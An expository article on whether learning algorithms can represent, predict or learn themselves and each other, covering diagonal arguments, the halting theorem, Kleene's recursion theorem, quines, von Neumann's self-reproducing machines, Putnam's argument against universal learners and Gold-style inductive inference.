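# Can a Universal Learning Algorithm Represent Itself? Diagonal Limits on Learners That Model Themselves and Each Other

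## What would it mean for a learner to represent itself?

A learning algorithm, or learner, is a rule that takes a finite record of data and returns a hypothesis about the data's source or a prediction of the next item. Computer scientists and philosophers have long asked whether a single learner could cope with every pattern that a computer program can produce. But a learner that runs on a computer is itself a program, and so are the other learners it might meet. A fully general learner would therefore have to cope with data that it, or something equally complicated, helped produce.

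Logicians studied similar problems before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor devised the diagonal argument, which proves that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing applied similar arguments to proofs and calculations, and found questions that no formal system can settle and tasks that no program can carry out. Their results limit what a learner can represent about itself, but how much depends on what "represent" means.

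### Programs and learners

The usual picture of a program goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). It describes a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Turing wrote the table as a string of letters and replaced the letters with digits, so that every machine has a number. For example, a machine that prints 010101… forever has a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. Another machine can read such a description as data, and Turing used this to design a universal machine, which takes the description of any machine and prints whatever that machine would print.

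A partial function is one whose program may run forever on some inputs, while a total function has a value on every input. A function is called computable, without further qualification, if some program always halts with the right answer. *Limits of Computational Learning* (Kötzing, 2012) formulates universality as the existence of one program u that takes the number p of any program and an input x, and returns whatever program p returns on x. The universal program is partial because it runs forever whenever p runs forever on x.

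Kötzing's notes open with the sequence 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, which fits the odd primes. If the next item is 15, the sequence instead fits the odd numbers that are not squares. One kind of learner outputs a program for the whole sequence and may change it as more data arrive. By the standard criterion, it succeeds if from some point on it keeps outputting the same correct program, though an observer may be unable to tell when that point has come. The other kind only predicts the next item. For sequences of 0s and 1s, *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines such a predictor as a function that takes any finite sequence and returns a probability for each of the two possible next digits.

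Naming a program and predicting the next item are different tasks. A learner that has named a program can run it to get the next item, but the program may run forever without producing that item, so a learner that must always answer cannot simply wait for it.

Kötzing also separates passive data sources from reactive ones. A passive source, such as the sequence of odd primes, stays the same whatever the learner guesses. A reactive source can read the learner's guess before producing its next item, which makes learning from it a different problem. A learner that tries to learn its own behaviour may face a reactive source.

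### Four senses of self-representation

A self-model is a learner's internal representation of its own program or behaviour. There are at least four kinds, and a learner can have some without the others.

In the least demanding sense, a learner represents itself if it contains its own code, meaning that its text is available to it as data to copy, inspect or run. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a programmer can give any program this access, even though it sounds circular for a text to include a copy of itself. This does not amount to much self-knowledge, since a program that prints its own text and stops has a complete self-description but makes no predictions. A self-description in the data, however, can make learning very easy. Kötzing considers functions whose first value is the number of a program for the function itself, so a learner only has to read that value to find a correct program.

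A separate question is whether a learner belongs to its own hypothesis class, the set of possible data sources it considers. If the class contains every program up to some length and the learner's own program is shorter than that, the learner is in the class automatically. Very general learners can fall outside their own class. Sterkenburg discusses a predictor that takes a weighted average over all computable probability measures, and points out that this average is not itself computable. The predictor is therefore not among the sources it considers.

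A learner predicts its own outputs if it has the right value, or a suitable probability, for what it is about to do. The difficulty depends on how the learner behaves. A learner that always returns 0 can store a one-line prediction that it will return 0, without containing a copy of its own code. This is harder for a learner that looks up its own prediction before acting.

The fourth sense is knowing or proving that a given program is one's own. Suppose a learner's class contains the learner's own program as entry 5,012. The learner might give that entry a reasonable weight and correctly work out what it will do next, without recognising the program as its own. A learner could also find a program that behaves exactly as it does and still not have found its own, because every computable function has infinitely many programs. Adding useless instructions to a program gives a new program for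 the same function.

### The diagonal argument

Take four programs, each of which returns 0 or 1 on each of four inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Program 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0, 1. Swapping 0 and 1 gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which cannot be a row in the table because it differs from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2, and so on. If we add it as a fifth row, along with a fifth input, the table has a longer diagonal, and swapping that gives another missing row. The same method works for an infinite table and gives Cantor's result.

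Yanofsky observes in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that the new row only has to differ from every old row somewhere, so the recipe doesn't need the diagonal. For example, pairing program 1 with input 2, program 2 with input 1, program 3 with input 4 and program 4 with input 3 picks out four 1s. Changing each to 0 gives the row 0, 0, 0, 0, which is not in the table either. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a role in these proofs and leaves the question open. The diagonal is the convenient choice when the inputs are themselves programs, because "program 3 on input 3" is then a program running on its own description.

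Now let the outputs be any whole numbers, and suppose that a computable function f(i, x) listed all the total computable functions, so that f(1, x) is the first of them, f(2, x) the second, and so on. Define

g(x) = f(x, x) + 1.

A program can compute g(x) by computing f(x, x), which always finishes, and adding 1. So g is a total computable function and must appear in the list at some place k, which means g(x) = f(k, x) for every x. Setting x = k gives f(k, k) + 1 = f(k, k), which is impossible, so no such f exists. The total computable functions can be numbered, as Sterkenburg notes, but no program can produce the numbering.

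Partial functions avoid this problem. The universal program u lists all of them, including g(x) = u(x, x) + 1, which has some number k. The equation u(k, k) = u(k, k) + 1 is not a contradiction here, because u runs forever on (k, k) and neither side has a value. However, the list mixes programs that halt on every input with programs that don't, and no program can decide, for every program on the list, which kind it is.

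### What Gödel, Church and Turing proved

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (Gödel, 1931) concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules such that a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. Gödel numbered the formulas and proofs, which turned statements about provability into statements of arithmetic. He then constructed a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "G has no proof in this system". If G had a proof, the system could verify it and so prove that G has a proof, which would make the system inconsistent. If a consistent system proved the negation of G, it would prove that a proof of G exists while also proving, for each particular number, that the number does not encode one. Gödel ruled this out by assuming a condition called ω-consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser later modified the sentence so that plain consistency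 is enough. Therefore, any consistent system of this kind that can handle addition and multiplication of whole numbers has a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. It follows, as Gödel's second theorem states, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, asked instead which functions a person could calculate by following rules. Church used the λ-calculus, a notation in which everything is a function and calculating means substituting arguments into functions. Some formulas reach a normal form, where no substitutions remain, and others never do. Church proved that no computable test can tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* outlines the proof, which starts from a list A₁, A₂, … of the formulas that have a normal form. Given such a test, one could calculate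 a function E by letting E(n) be m + 1 if Aₙ applied to n reduces to a number m, and 1 otherwise. E would then have a formula with a normal form, so that formula would be on the list as some Aₖ. But E(k) would differ from the result of applying Aₖ to k, which is a contradiction.

Church then extended the result to first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, for this logic. *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (Church, 1936) describes it as the problem of finding an effective method that determines whether any given formula is provable. Church and Turing showed that no such method exists. As Turing explained, this differs from Gödel's result that there are particular sentences a system cannot settle.

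Turing reached the same conclusion using machines that are supposed to print digits forever. He called a machine "circle-free" if it does print infinitely many. Suppose that some device could determine from a machine's description whether the machine is circle-free. Turing combined this device with the universal machine to make a new machine, H. H goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3, … and tests whether each one describes a circle-free machine. When it finds the n-th such machine, it calculates the first n digits of that machine's sequence and prints the n-th. Each of these steps finishes, so H is circle-free. But H eventually reaches its own number. Its instructions then require it to calculate its own digits up to and including the one it is about to print, which it can never finish doing, so H is not circle-free. This contradiction shows that the device cannot exist. The proof works without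 swapping any digits, because H's instructions make its next digit depend on that same digit.

Turing derived from this that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0, and from that he derived the unsolvability of the *Entscheidungsproblem*. Textbooks often credit the same paper with the halting theorem, by which no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the theorem nor the word "halt" in Turing's paper. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think a qualified credit to Turing is reasonable, since the printing and halting problems can easily be translated into each other.

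The modern proof is short. Suppose that there were a tester, a program that takes any program p and any input x and always answers correctly whether p halts on x. Use it to write a program q that takes a program p as its input:

1. Run the tester on program p with input p.
2. If the answer is "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "does not halt", halt.

Suppose we run q on its own text. If q halts, the tester outputs "halts", which makes q loop. If q does not halt, the tester outputs "does not halt", which makes q halt. Both cases are contradictions, so the tester cannot exist.

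Hamkins and Nenu note that the argument works for essentially any notion of computation, including machines that can consult an outside source of answers, so long as the tester is a program of the same sort as the programs it tests. They also quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who sees the proof as formalising an old argument against perfect introspection: someone who could determine what they would do ten seconds from now could then do something else. This seems right as a reading of q, but q is a rather perverse program. Plenty of programs halt for obvious reasons, and a tester could be right about all of those. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within that limit, and a program that returns to exactly the same state will never halt. The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program, including those written to exploit it.

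### Lawvere's theorem and the three ingredients

These proofs are very similar, and Lawvere (2006) gives a common theorem behind them in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, which first appeared in 1969. Lawvere states the theorem in the language of category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Yanofsky restates it with ordinary sets and functions, roughly as follows.

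Let T be a set of names and Y a set of possible outputs. Let f(i, x) be the output of the thing named i on input x, where x is also a name. Suppose that every function from T to Y can be written as f(i, x) for some fixed i. Then every function α from Y to Y has a fixed point, an output y with α(y) = y.

For the proof, take any α and define g(x) = α(f(x, x)). Since f covers everything, g has a name k, meaning that g(x) = f(k, x) for every x. Setting x = k gives f(k, k) = g(k) = α(f(k, k)), so f(k, k) is a fixed point of α.

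Lawvere remarks that the diagonal argument is the contrapositive of this theorem: if some α has no fixed point, then f cannot cover everything. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point, and neither does adding 1 to a number.

Read forwards, the theorem almost never applies to bare sets, because any set with two or more members has some rule without a fixed point. It can apply when only certain functions count, such as those that a program can compute or a formula can express, and Yanofsky points out that the proof needs only the one function g to have a name. Gödel's sentence G is a fixed point of this kind. The outputs are sentences, with provably equivalent ones treated as the same, and the rule α takes a sentence S to the statement that S has no proof. Kleene's recursion theorem follows from the same scheme. The construction therefore rules out some kinds of self-representation and produces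 others, depending on whether the rule applied to the outputs has a fixed point.

A diagonal argument thus needs three things: a representation that covers all behaviours of some kind, a way to look up f(x, x) and alter the result to get a behaviour of the same kind, and an alteration with no fixed point. Removing any one of these avoids the contradiction, but usually means losing something else as well.

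| Representation | Covers every behaviour of its kind | Means to act on it | Change with no fixed point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computable list of all total computable functions | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Yes: add 1 | Contradiction, so no such list exists |
| A computable list of some total computable functions | No | Yes | Yes: add 1 | g is a total computable function that the list omits |
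| All total computable functions, numbered by no program | Yes | No: no program can look up f(x, x) | Yes: add 1 | The numbering exists but g is not computable |
| The universal program's list of all partial functions | Yes | Yes | No: adding 1 to an endless run leaves an endless run | g is in the list and has no value at its own number |

These conditions apply unevenly to the four senses in which a learner can represent itself. A program that contains its own code can run itself on its own description, which supplies part of what a diagonal argument needs but causes no contradiction by itself. To say that a hypothesis class includes every computable source is to claim full coverage. The change of output needed for a contradiction can come from the learner, if it acts against its own predictions, or from outside, as in Hilary Putnam's argument against universal learning, where the data always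 go against the learner's forecast. A learner that does what it predicts it will do makes no such change. If the outputs are probabilities, even a reversal can be harmless, because changing p to 1 − p leaves 1/2 the same.

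## Can a program contain a complete description of itself?

A program can contain a complete description of itself, though there is a familiar argument that it can't. If a machine uses a description of itself, that description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and a description of that, without end. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of a NASA study on self-replicating machines, reports this objection and a variant about perception. A machine that tried to get its description by inspecting itself would seem unable to inspect the part that does the inspecting.

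A program can have its whole text available by storing about half of it and constructing the rest when it runs. The objection wrongly assumes that the program must store every character.

### A program that prints itself

Here is a complete program in five lines. The instructions are in English, but most programming languages have an equivalent.

```
Let t be the text between the square brackets below.
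Print t, then print t again inside square brackets.
[Let t be the text between the square brackets below.
Print t, then print t again inside square brackets.
]
```

The text t consists of the two instructions, each followed by a line break. Printing t once gives the first two lines of the program, and printing it again inside square brackets gives the other three. The output therefore matches the program exactly.

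The brackets in this program hold a copy of the instructions but no further brackets. So no part of the program is a copy of the whole, and the program contains no description of the description. It avoids a regress by using t twice, first as the instructions and then as the text that the instructions refer to.

Programmers call a self-printing program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Printing is not essential, however. A small change produces a program that measures itself:

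```
Let t be the text between the square brackets below.
Let s be t followed by t inside square brackets.
Print the number of characters in s.
[Let t be the text between the square brackets below.
Let s be t followed by t inside square brackets.
Print the number of characters in s.
]
```

Here s is the text of the entire program, so the program prints its own length. The third instruction could instead search s for a particular word, translate s into another language, or run s. Anyone who changes the instruction need only make the same change inside the brackets.

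### Kleene's second recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene proved the general result in 1938. According to Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, the statement and the complete proof took up two lines of a short note. Write {e}(x) for the output of program number e on input x. The theorem relies on two facts about the numbering of programs:

1. Every computable partial function has a program number.
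2. A computable function S can build an input into a program. If program e takes two inputs, then S(e, y) is the number of a program that takes one, with {S(e, y)}(x) = {e}(y, x).

The theorem states that for every computable partial function f(z, x) there is a number z such that, for every x,

{z}(x) = f(z, x).

The function f can be any task that takes a program number and an ordinary input. The theorem guarantees that some program carries out this task on its own number. The equation also covers inputs on which both sides run forever.

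The proof has four steps:

1. Define g(t, x) = f(S(t, t), x). A program can compute this by first working out S(t, t) and then running the program for f.
2. By the first fact, g has a program number e, so {e}(t, x) = f(S(t, t), x).
3. Let z = S(e, e), which is program e with its own number built in as the first input.
4. Then {z}(x) = {S(e, e)}(x) = {e}(e, x) = f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x).

The diagonal here is S(t, t), where a program receives its own number. In the program that measures itself, e corresponds to the three instructions and S to adding a text in brackets. Program z stores e rather than its own number, which it calculates as S(e, e) at the start of each run.

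The proof is short and can look like a trick. When some of his students asked how he had found it, Kleene said he just "fiddled around" with the second fact, though Moschovakis suspects that similar results in the λ-calculus had guided him.

The theorem also justifies ordinary recursion, in which a program calls itself. Let f(z, x) be 1 when x is 0, and x times {z}(x − 1) otherwise. The resulting program computes factorials. On input 3, it calls itself on 2, that call makes another on 1, and that one makes another on 0, which returns 1. The answer is 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6.

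### Machines that build machines

John von Neumann met the same problem in a physical form when he asked how a machine could build another machine like itself. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, describe the design he had reached by 1948. A building unit reads an encoded description on a tape and constructs whatever the tape describes. A copying unit duplicates any tape, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes these three units, the machine builds a second set of them and gives it a copy of the tape, so the offspring can reproduce in the same way.

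The tape does not need to describe itself, because the copying unit duplicates it without interpreting it. Von Neumann thus used the tape in the same two ways that the self-printing program uses t. *Theoretical Background* adds that his original design kept two copies of the instructions, partly because he feared that a program copying itself might look paradoxical. One copy is enough if the machine reads it twice. Living cells similarly use their DNA as instructions for making proteins and copy it separately for their offspring.

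In *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*, the computer scientist John Case recalls learning in a conversation with Kleene that Kleene had used the recursion theorem to understand von Neumann's construction. This amazed Case, who had used von Neumann's construction to understand Kleene's proof.

Von Neumann worked out one version of a self-reproducing machine in detail, on a grid of cells that each have 29 possible states. A single machine with its tape would fill about 200,000 cells, according to Taylor and Dorin. The first computer implementation, which simplified the design somewhat, did not appear until 1995. The design does not cover fuel or repair and assumes a supply of suitable parts, so it leaves open whether a machine could reproduce itself with real materials.

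Later researchers found other ways around the regress. In work that *Theoretical Background* summarises, C. Y. Lee and James Thatcher designed machines that start with no complete description of themselves in memory. A hidden circuit writes out a description of everything except itself. The circuit is so simple that the machine can infer its structure from what the circuit has written, which completes the description. Richard Laing designed a machine with no stored description, which builds a small analyser that moves over it, identifies its parts one by one and reports back. This also answers the objection about perception, because the inspection can happen in stages and nothing has to take in the whole machine at once.

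A machine that can use its own description does not have to produce an exact copy of itself. In *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964), the logician John Myhill considered machines that build distorted copies, such as mirror images. He also described a line of machines in which each generation is a better automatic theorem prover than the last. According to Case, the paper was apparently the first published link between computability theory and self-reproducing machines, although Myhill did not use the recursion theorem.

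Myhill's theorem provers are a counterexample to another popular claim, that a machine can only make machines simpler than itself. Gödel's second theorem suggests one way to build a series of machines that each prove more than the last. Suppose the first machine derives theorems from a set of true axioms about arithmetic. It could build a second machine with the same axioms and one more, stating that the original axioms are consistent. The second machine can prove everything the first could and at least one thing it couldn't, and it can build a stronger third machine in the same way. But the first machine cannot prove the axiom it adds, and the improvement depends on the original axioms being sound, which the machines do not check.

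Case later used the recursion theorem to control what machines build over several generations. *Periodicity in generations of automata* (1974) shows that for any whole number n ≥ 1, there are n different machines such that the first builds the second, the second builds the third, and so on until the last builds the first again. The machines can also carry out any computing tasks their designer assigns.

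This is possible because each machine can contain the same program together with a counter, a number from 1 to n. The program constructs its own text, raises the number by one (or returns it to 1 after n) and builds the machine with that text and number. With n = 1 this is ordinary self-reproduction. If the program instead stops building when it reaches n, the line ends with a sterile machine. Case, who also proved a result of this kind, suggests that genetic engineers could use the idea to make an organism released to control a pest die out after a set number of generations, in case it became a pest itself.

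Some animals reproduce in cycles. The jellyfish *Aurelia* alternates between an attached polyp and a free-swimming medusa, which gives a period of two, and some parasites that live in different hosts in turn have a period of three. Case found no organism with a longer period and asks why not. The theorem shows only that a longer period is logically possible.

### Looking in a mirror

Case reads the recursion theorem as a statement about self-knowledge. On this reading, a program begins by looking in a mirror, where it sees its complete code. It then uses the image as data, along with its ordinary input, in whatever task the programmer has chosen. Case calls the image a perfect self-model, and explains the absence of a regress by saying that the copy lies outside the program, as a reflection does. (A footnote specifies a corner mirror, so that the image is not reversed.)

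The mirror comparison explains well what a program can do with its code, but it could mislead about how the program gets that code. A mirror shows an object as it is now, whereas a program of Kleene's kind reconstructs its text from a part that the programmer stored in advance. If someone adds the line "Do nothing." to the self-printing program, just above the brackets, and leaves the bracketed text alone, the program still prints the original five lines. Those lines are no longer its own text, and Laing's analyser would find the extra line.

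The image also leaves out everything that changes during a run, such as the contents of memory, and a machine that tries to record its own current state faces separate limits. Nothing in the image marks it as the program's own text. In the program that measures itself, s is just a string of characters, and proving that s is the program's text is a further task.

To find out what self-knowledge is useful for, Case asked how the recursion theorem relates to other features of programming in a programming system. A programming system is a numbering of programs for all the computable partial functions that includes a universal program. A control structure is a way of making new programs out of old ones. If-then-else, for instance, takes three programs and makes one that runs the first as a test, then runs the second or the third depending on the result. The recursion theorem can also act as a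 control structure, since it takes a program for the task f and makes the program z that applies f to z itself. A system implements a control structure if some computable procedure makes the new program from the old ones.

James Royer, whose 1987 dissertation Case supervised, proved that a programming system can implement either self-reference or if-then-else without the other, but that any system with both also implements every other control structure. Case concludes that in this sense "decision branching and self-reflection are complementary".

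A system that fails to implement if-then-else still has a program for every computable partial function, including those that involve branching. It only lacks a computable procedure for assembling such programs from their pieces. Ordinary programming languages have both self-reference and if-then-else, so their users never see one without the other. Case also noticed that Royer's proof depended heavily on being able to compute z from f. Whether a similar result holds for self-reference alone, where z only has to exist, was still under investigation when Case wrote.

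### A program that tries to predict itself

It might seem that a program with its full text could find out what it will do by running that text. Consider a program d with these instructions:

1. Construct the text of d.
2. Run that text on the current input x.
3. If the result is 0, output 1. If the result is anything else, output 0.

The recursion theorem guarantees that d exists, since the last two steps define a computable partial function of a program and an input. If d outputs 0 on x, then the run in step 2 also gives 0, so d outputs 1. If d outputs something other than 0, then the run gives the same result, so d outputs 0. Both cases are impossible, so d never halts on any input.

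The program constructs its own text and starts to run it. The simulated copy does the same, which starts a third copy, and so on, so none of them ever reaches step 3. The description contains no infinite regress, but running it creates one.

There is no contradiction here, because a partial function may lack a value. A contradiction follows if step 2 instead runs a tester that must always return an answer, as in the proof of the halting theorem. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) and *Math 260A — Mathematical Logic — Scribe Notes* (Foster, 2012) use the recursion theorem to give proofs of this kind. In these proofs the program produces its own text, instead of receiving it as input as in the usual proof.

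The reversal in step 3 makes it easy to see that d never halts, but d would still never halt if step 3 were "Output the result", so that its output matched its prediction. Simulating one step of a program takes at least one step. A program that halted after 500 steps would therefore need at least 500 steps to simulate its whole run, plus the steps it spent constructing its text, which is more than 500 in total. The same contradiction arises for any finite number of steps. The factorial program avoids the problem because each run waits for a run on a smaller input, and the chain ends at 0.

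A time limit guarantees that d gives an answer, but not that it predicts its own output. Suppose that d runs its text for at most 1,000 steps and outputs 0 if the simulation has not finished by then. By the same counting argument, the simulation cannot finish in time, so d halts and outputs 0. Although d has its complete code and spends nearly all its time simulating itself, the 0 comes from the default rather than the simulation. *Recursion, Evolution and Conscious Self* (Arvanitakis, 2020) proposes that programs which take their own code as input could learn from experience how long to wait for an answer. This may well help with simulations that finish eventually, but d would still run out of time however often it raised its limit.

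## Can one computable learner learn every computable pattern?

No computable learner can learn to predict every computable pattern. Given any program that predicts the next item of a sequence, a second program can run the first and always output a different item from the one predicted. How much this rules out depends on what counts as learning, and researchers have tried progressively weaker standards. Under the weakest of these, one computable learner does learn every computable pattern, but its hypotheses can be useless for predicting what comes next.

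### Putnam's two conditions

In the 1950s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was developing an inductive logic, a system for calculating how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam argued in 1963 that no such system could be fully adequate. He treated an inductive logic as the design of a learning machine and asked whether there could be a "cleverest possible" one. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out two conditions that such a machine would have to meet. For sequences of 0s and 1s they are roughly as follows:

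1. It learns every computable pattern. If the sequence follows a computable rule, then from some point on the machine always gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2.
2. It is itself computable.

Putnam included the first condition because he thought scientists would eventually notice any computable pattern, so a reconstruction of their reasoning should too. Without something like the second condition, no one could follow the system as a method. Putnam's own version of the second condition was weaker and made his proof more complicated. It required only that one could compute, for any computable rule and any stage, how many more confirming digits would push the probability above 1/2.

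To see that nothing meets both conditions, take any computable predictor and build a sequence one digit at a time:

1. Run the predictor on the digits so far.
2. Add a digit to which it gives probability 1/2 or less.
3. Go back to the first step.

At least one digit always qualifies, because the two probabilities add up to 1. The procedure is a program, so the sequence follows a computable rule. But the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2, so it fails the first condition. (Some predictors only supply closer and closer approximations to their probabilities, and a program may then be unable to confirm that a value is exactly 1/2. It can instead pick a digit whose probability is certainly below 0.51, which does nearly as much damage.)

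Logarithmic loss measures how badly a predictor does. A predictor that gave probability r to the digit that occurred loses log₂(1/r) bits, which is 0 if it was certain and correct, and 1 if it gave even odds. A predictor loses at least one bit on every digit of its defeating sequence.

Every predictor fails on some sequence, but there is no computable sequence on which all predictors fail. This is because a predictor that contains a program for a sequence can run it and predict the sequence perfectly.

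### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor that only counts digits. If a sequence of n digits contains k 1s, the rule assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next digit being 1. The table shows the first six steps of the procedure, with ties broken towards 1.

| Digits so far | Probability of 1 | Digit added | Probability the rule gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
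| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The product of the last column is 1/140, so the rule's total loss is log₂ 140, or about 7.13 bits. Giving even odds every time would have lost only 6 bits. The sequence continues 101010… forever, because the 1s either equal the 0s in number, which makes the next digit 1, or outnumber them by one, which makes it 0. Laplace's rule learns that half the digits are 1s, but it ignores their order, so it never learns the pattern.

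It is easy to write a predictor that does better here. One example starts with even odds and then assigns probability 0.9 to each digit differing from the one before. The procedure defeats it with the sequence 111111…, which Laplace's rule predicts well. Averaging the two predictors' probabilities gives a third computable predictor, which the procedure defeats with a sequence that begins with nine 1s and a 0.

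Carnap answered Putnam by rejecting the first condition. Putnam's example was a law that makes the items at prime-numbered positions red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He was interested only in laws of finite span, in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. This avoids the theorem, since a computable predictor can learn every exact rule of that kind. But it gives up universality, and Laplace's rule still fails, because it can't learn 101010…, in which each digit depends only on the one before it.

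Putnam thought that ordinary scientific practice could meet both conditions. Scientists propose hypotheses over time and use the earliest one that fits all the data, so they eventually settle on the true rule if anyone proposes it. Sterkenburg objects that this compares a general scheme with a specific method. The objection seems right, because once we specify a computable way of proposing hypotheses, the result is a computable predictor with its own defeating sequence. If the source of hypotheses stays unspecified, a probabilistic system can use the same source.

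### Programs that run the learner

The defeating sequence comes from a machine that contains the learner, so Putnam's argument also limits how well learners can model each other. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers predictors that name the next digit. Given such a predictor p, let q be the program that runs p on the digits so far and outputs the opposite digit. The program q is only slightly longer than p, since it needs a few extra instructions to run p and swap 0 and 1.

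The program q is also a learner, because it takes a finite record of data and returns a prediction. If q starts with no data and adds each of its predictions to the record, it produces the sequence that defeats p. Therefore no computable learner can predict all computable learners, or even all those slightly longer than itself. q predicts its own sequence perfectly, but the sequence that p produces in the same way defeats q.

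More information about q would not help p predict q's output. By the recursion theorem, p could obtain its own text and use it to construct the text of q. But to compute q's output, p would have to run q, which would run p, and so on. Program d led to the same endless simulation, but p must always output a digit. If p stops the simulation after a time limit and outputs a default digit, q outputs the other digit.

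Letting p toss coins does not help much either. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann point out in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (2008) that a program can estimate p's probabilities to any desired accuracy and output the digit that p is less likely to predict, so p can do no better than random guessing. In all these cases q responds to p while p only observes q, unlike two players in a game, who respond to each other.

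### Identification in the limit

In the 1960s E. Mark Gold introduced identification in the limit, the standard model of learners that name programs. The learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of a function f, names a program after seeing each value, and must eventually settle on one that computes f.

One way to do this is learning by enumeration. The learner goes through a list of programs and names the first that agrees with all the data so far. Suppose its list contains programs for the odd numbers from 3 upwards, the odd numbers that are not squares, and the odd primes, in that order. If the data are 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, the learner names the first program until it reads 11, the second until it reads 17, and the third from then on.

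Learning by enumeration works for any class of functions that fits inside a computable list of total computable functions. The learner can check every program on the list against the data, and it never moves past a correct one. One such class is the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. They include most functions in everyday use.

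No program can list all the total computable functions, so this method does not extend to them. If the learner instead used the universal program's list of partial functions, it could wait forever for a program that never halts. Gold's theorem shows that no other computable learner can learn all the total computable functions either. The proof in Kötzing's notes uses the learner's changes of mind.

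No computable learner can identify every total computable function. Suppose one could. Any finite record of data could continue with 0s forever or with 1s forever. These are different computable functions, so the learner must end up with different programs for them, and on at least one it must abandon its current program. A second program can therefore search the possible finite continuations of the record and will always find one that makes the learner change its hypothesis. Repeating the search from each new record produces an infinite computable sequence on which the learner changes its hypothesis infinitely often. The learner never settles on a program for this sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

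Prediction is harder than identification if the predictor must answer on any data. Such a predictor succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, it always predicts the next item correctly. Every sequence it succeeds on therefore consists of a finite beginning followed by the predictor's own forecasts. A program can list all the finite beginnings and continue each one with those forecasts. So a predictor of this kind can learn only classes that fit inside a computable list, and Kötzing states that for each such class, some predictor of this kind can learn it. Again, this means that no such predictor can learn every total computable function.

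A learner that only has to name a program for a function can learn some functions that a predictor can't. Call a function self-describing if its first value is the number of a program that computes it. The learner can identify every self-describing function by naming that value. But for any predictor that always answers, the recursion theorem provides a program that first outputs its own number and then, at each later step, outputs the predictor's forecast plus 1. The function this program computes is self-describing, and the predictor is wrong about every value after the first.

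A predictor that is allowed to run forever on some data can learn the self-describing functions, because it can run the program that the first value names. *Mechanical Turkeys* finds a similar gap for sequences of 0s and 1s, where computable agents can extrapolate many types of computable sequence that no computable learner by enumeration can.

### Two learnable classes with an unlearnable union

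Jānis Bārzdiņš and, in 1975, Lenore and Manuel Blum proved that two computable learners cannot always be combined into one that learns everything either can. In their example, one learner identifies what are essentially the self-describing functions. The other identifies the functions that are 0 from some point on, by always guessing that the data so far will continue with 0s. No computable learner can identify every function in both classes.

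Suppose there were one, called h. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program that does the following:

1. Output the program's own number.
2. Search for a continuation of the outputs so far that makes h change its hypothesis.
3. Output that continuation and return to the second step.

The search always succeeds. The outputs so far could continue with 0s forever, or with a single 1 and then 0s forever. Both functions are in the second class, so h must identify both, which requires changing its hypothesis on at least one of them. The program therefore computes a total function. Its first value is the program's own number, so the function is in the first class, but h never settles on a hypothesis for it.

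The program in the proof can make h switch back and forth forever between relying on the first value and guessing 0s. Suppose the data are 17, 0, 0, 0, … and program 17 is taking a very long time to produce its fourth value. If it will never produce one, h must eventually stop relying on program 17 and guess 0s. But program 17 may just be slow. After h has switched to guessing 0s, a 5 may appear in the data, and program 17 may turn out to produce that 5 too, so h has to switch back.

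Case reads the theorem as a reason for science to include people with different ways of thinking, since no single researcher could learn everything that two of them can. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, describe Carl Smith's idea of team learning, in which several learners work on the same data and the team succeeds if one of them does. They imagine sending several robots to explore a planet when no single robot could learn every model of how the planet works. A team of two can learn the union of the Blums' classes, but no program can watch the team and reliably settle on the successful member, because that program and the team would together be a single learner for the union.

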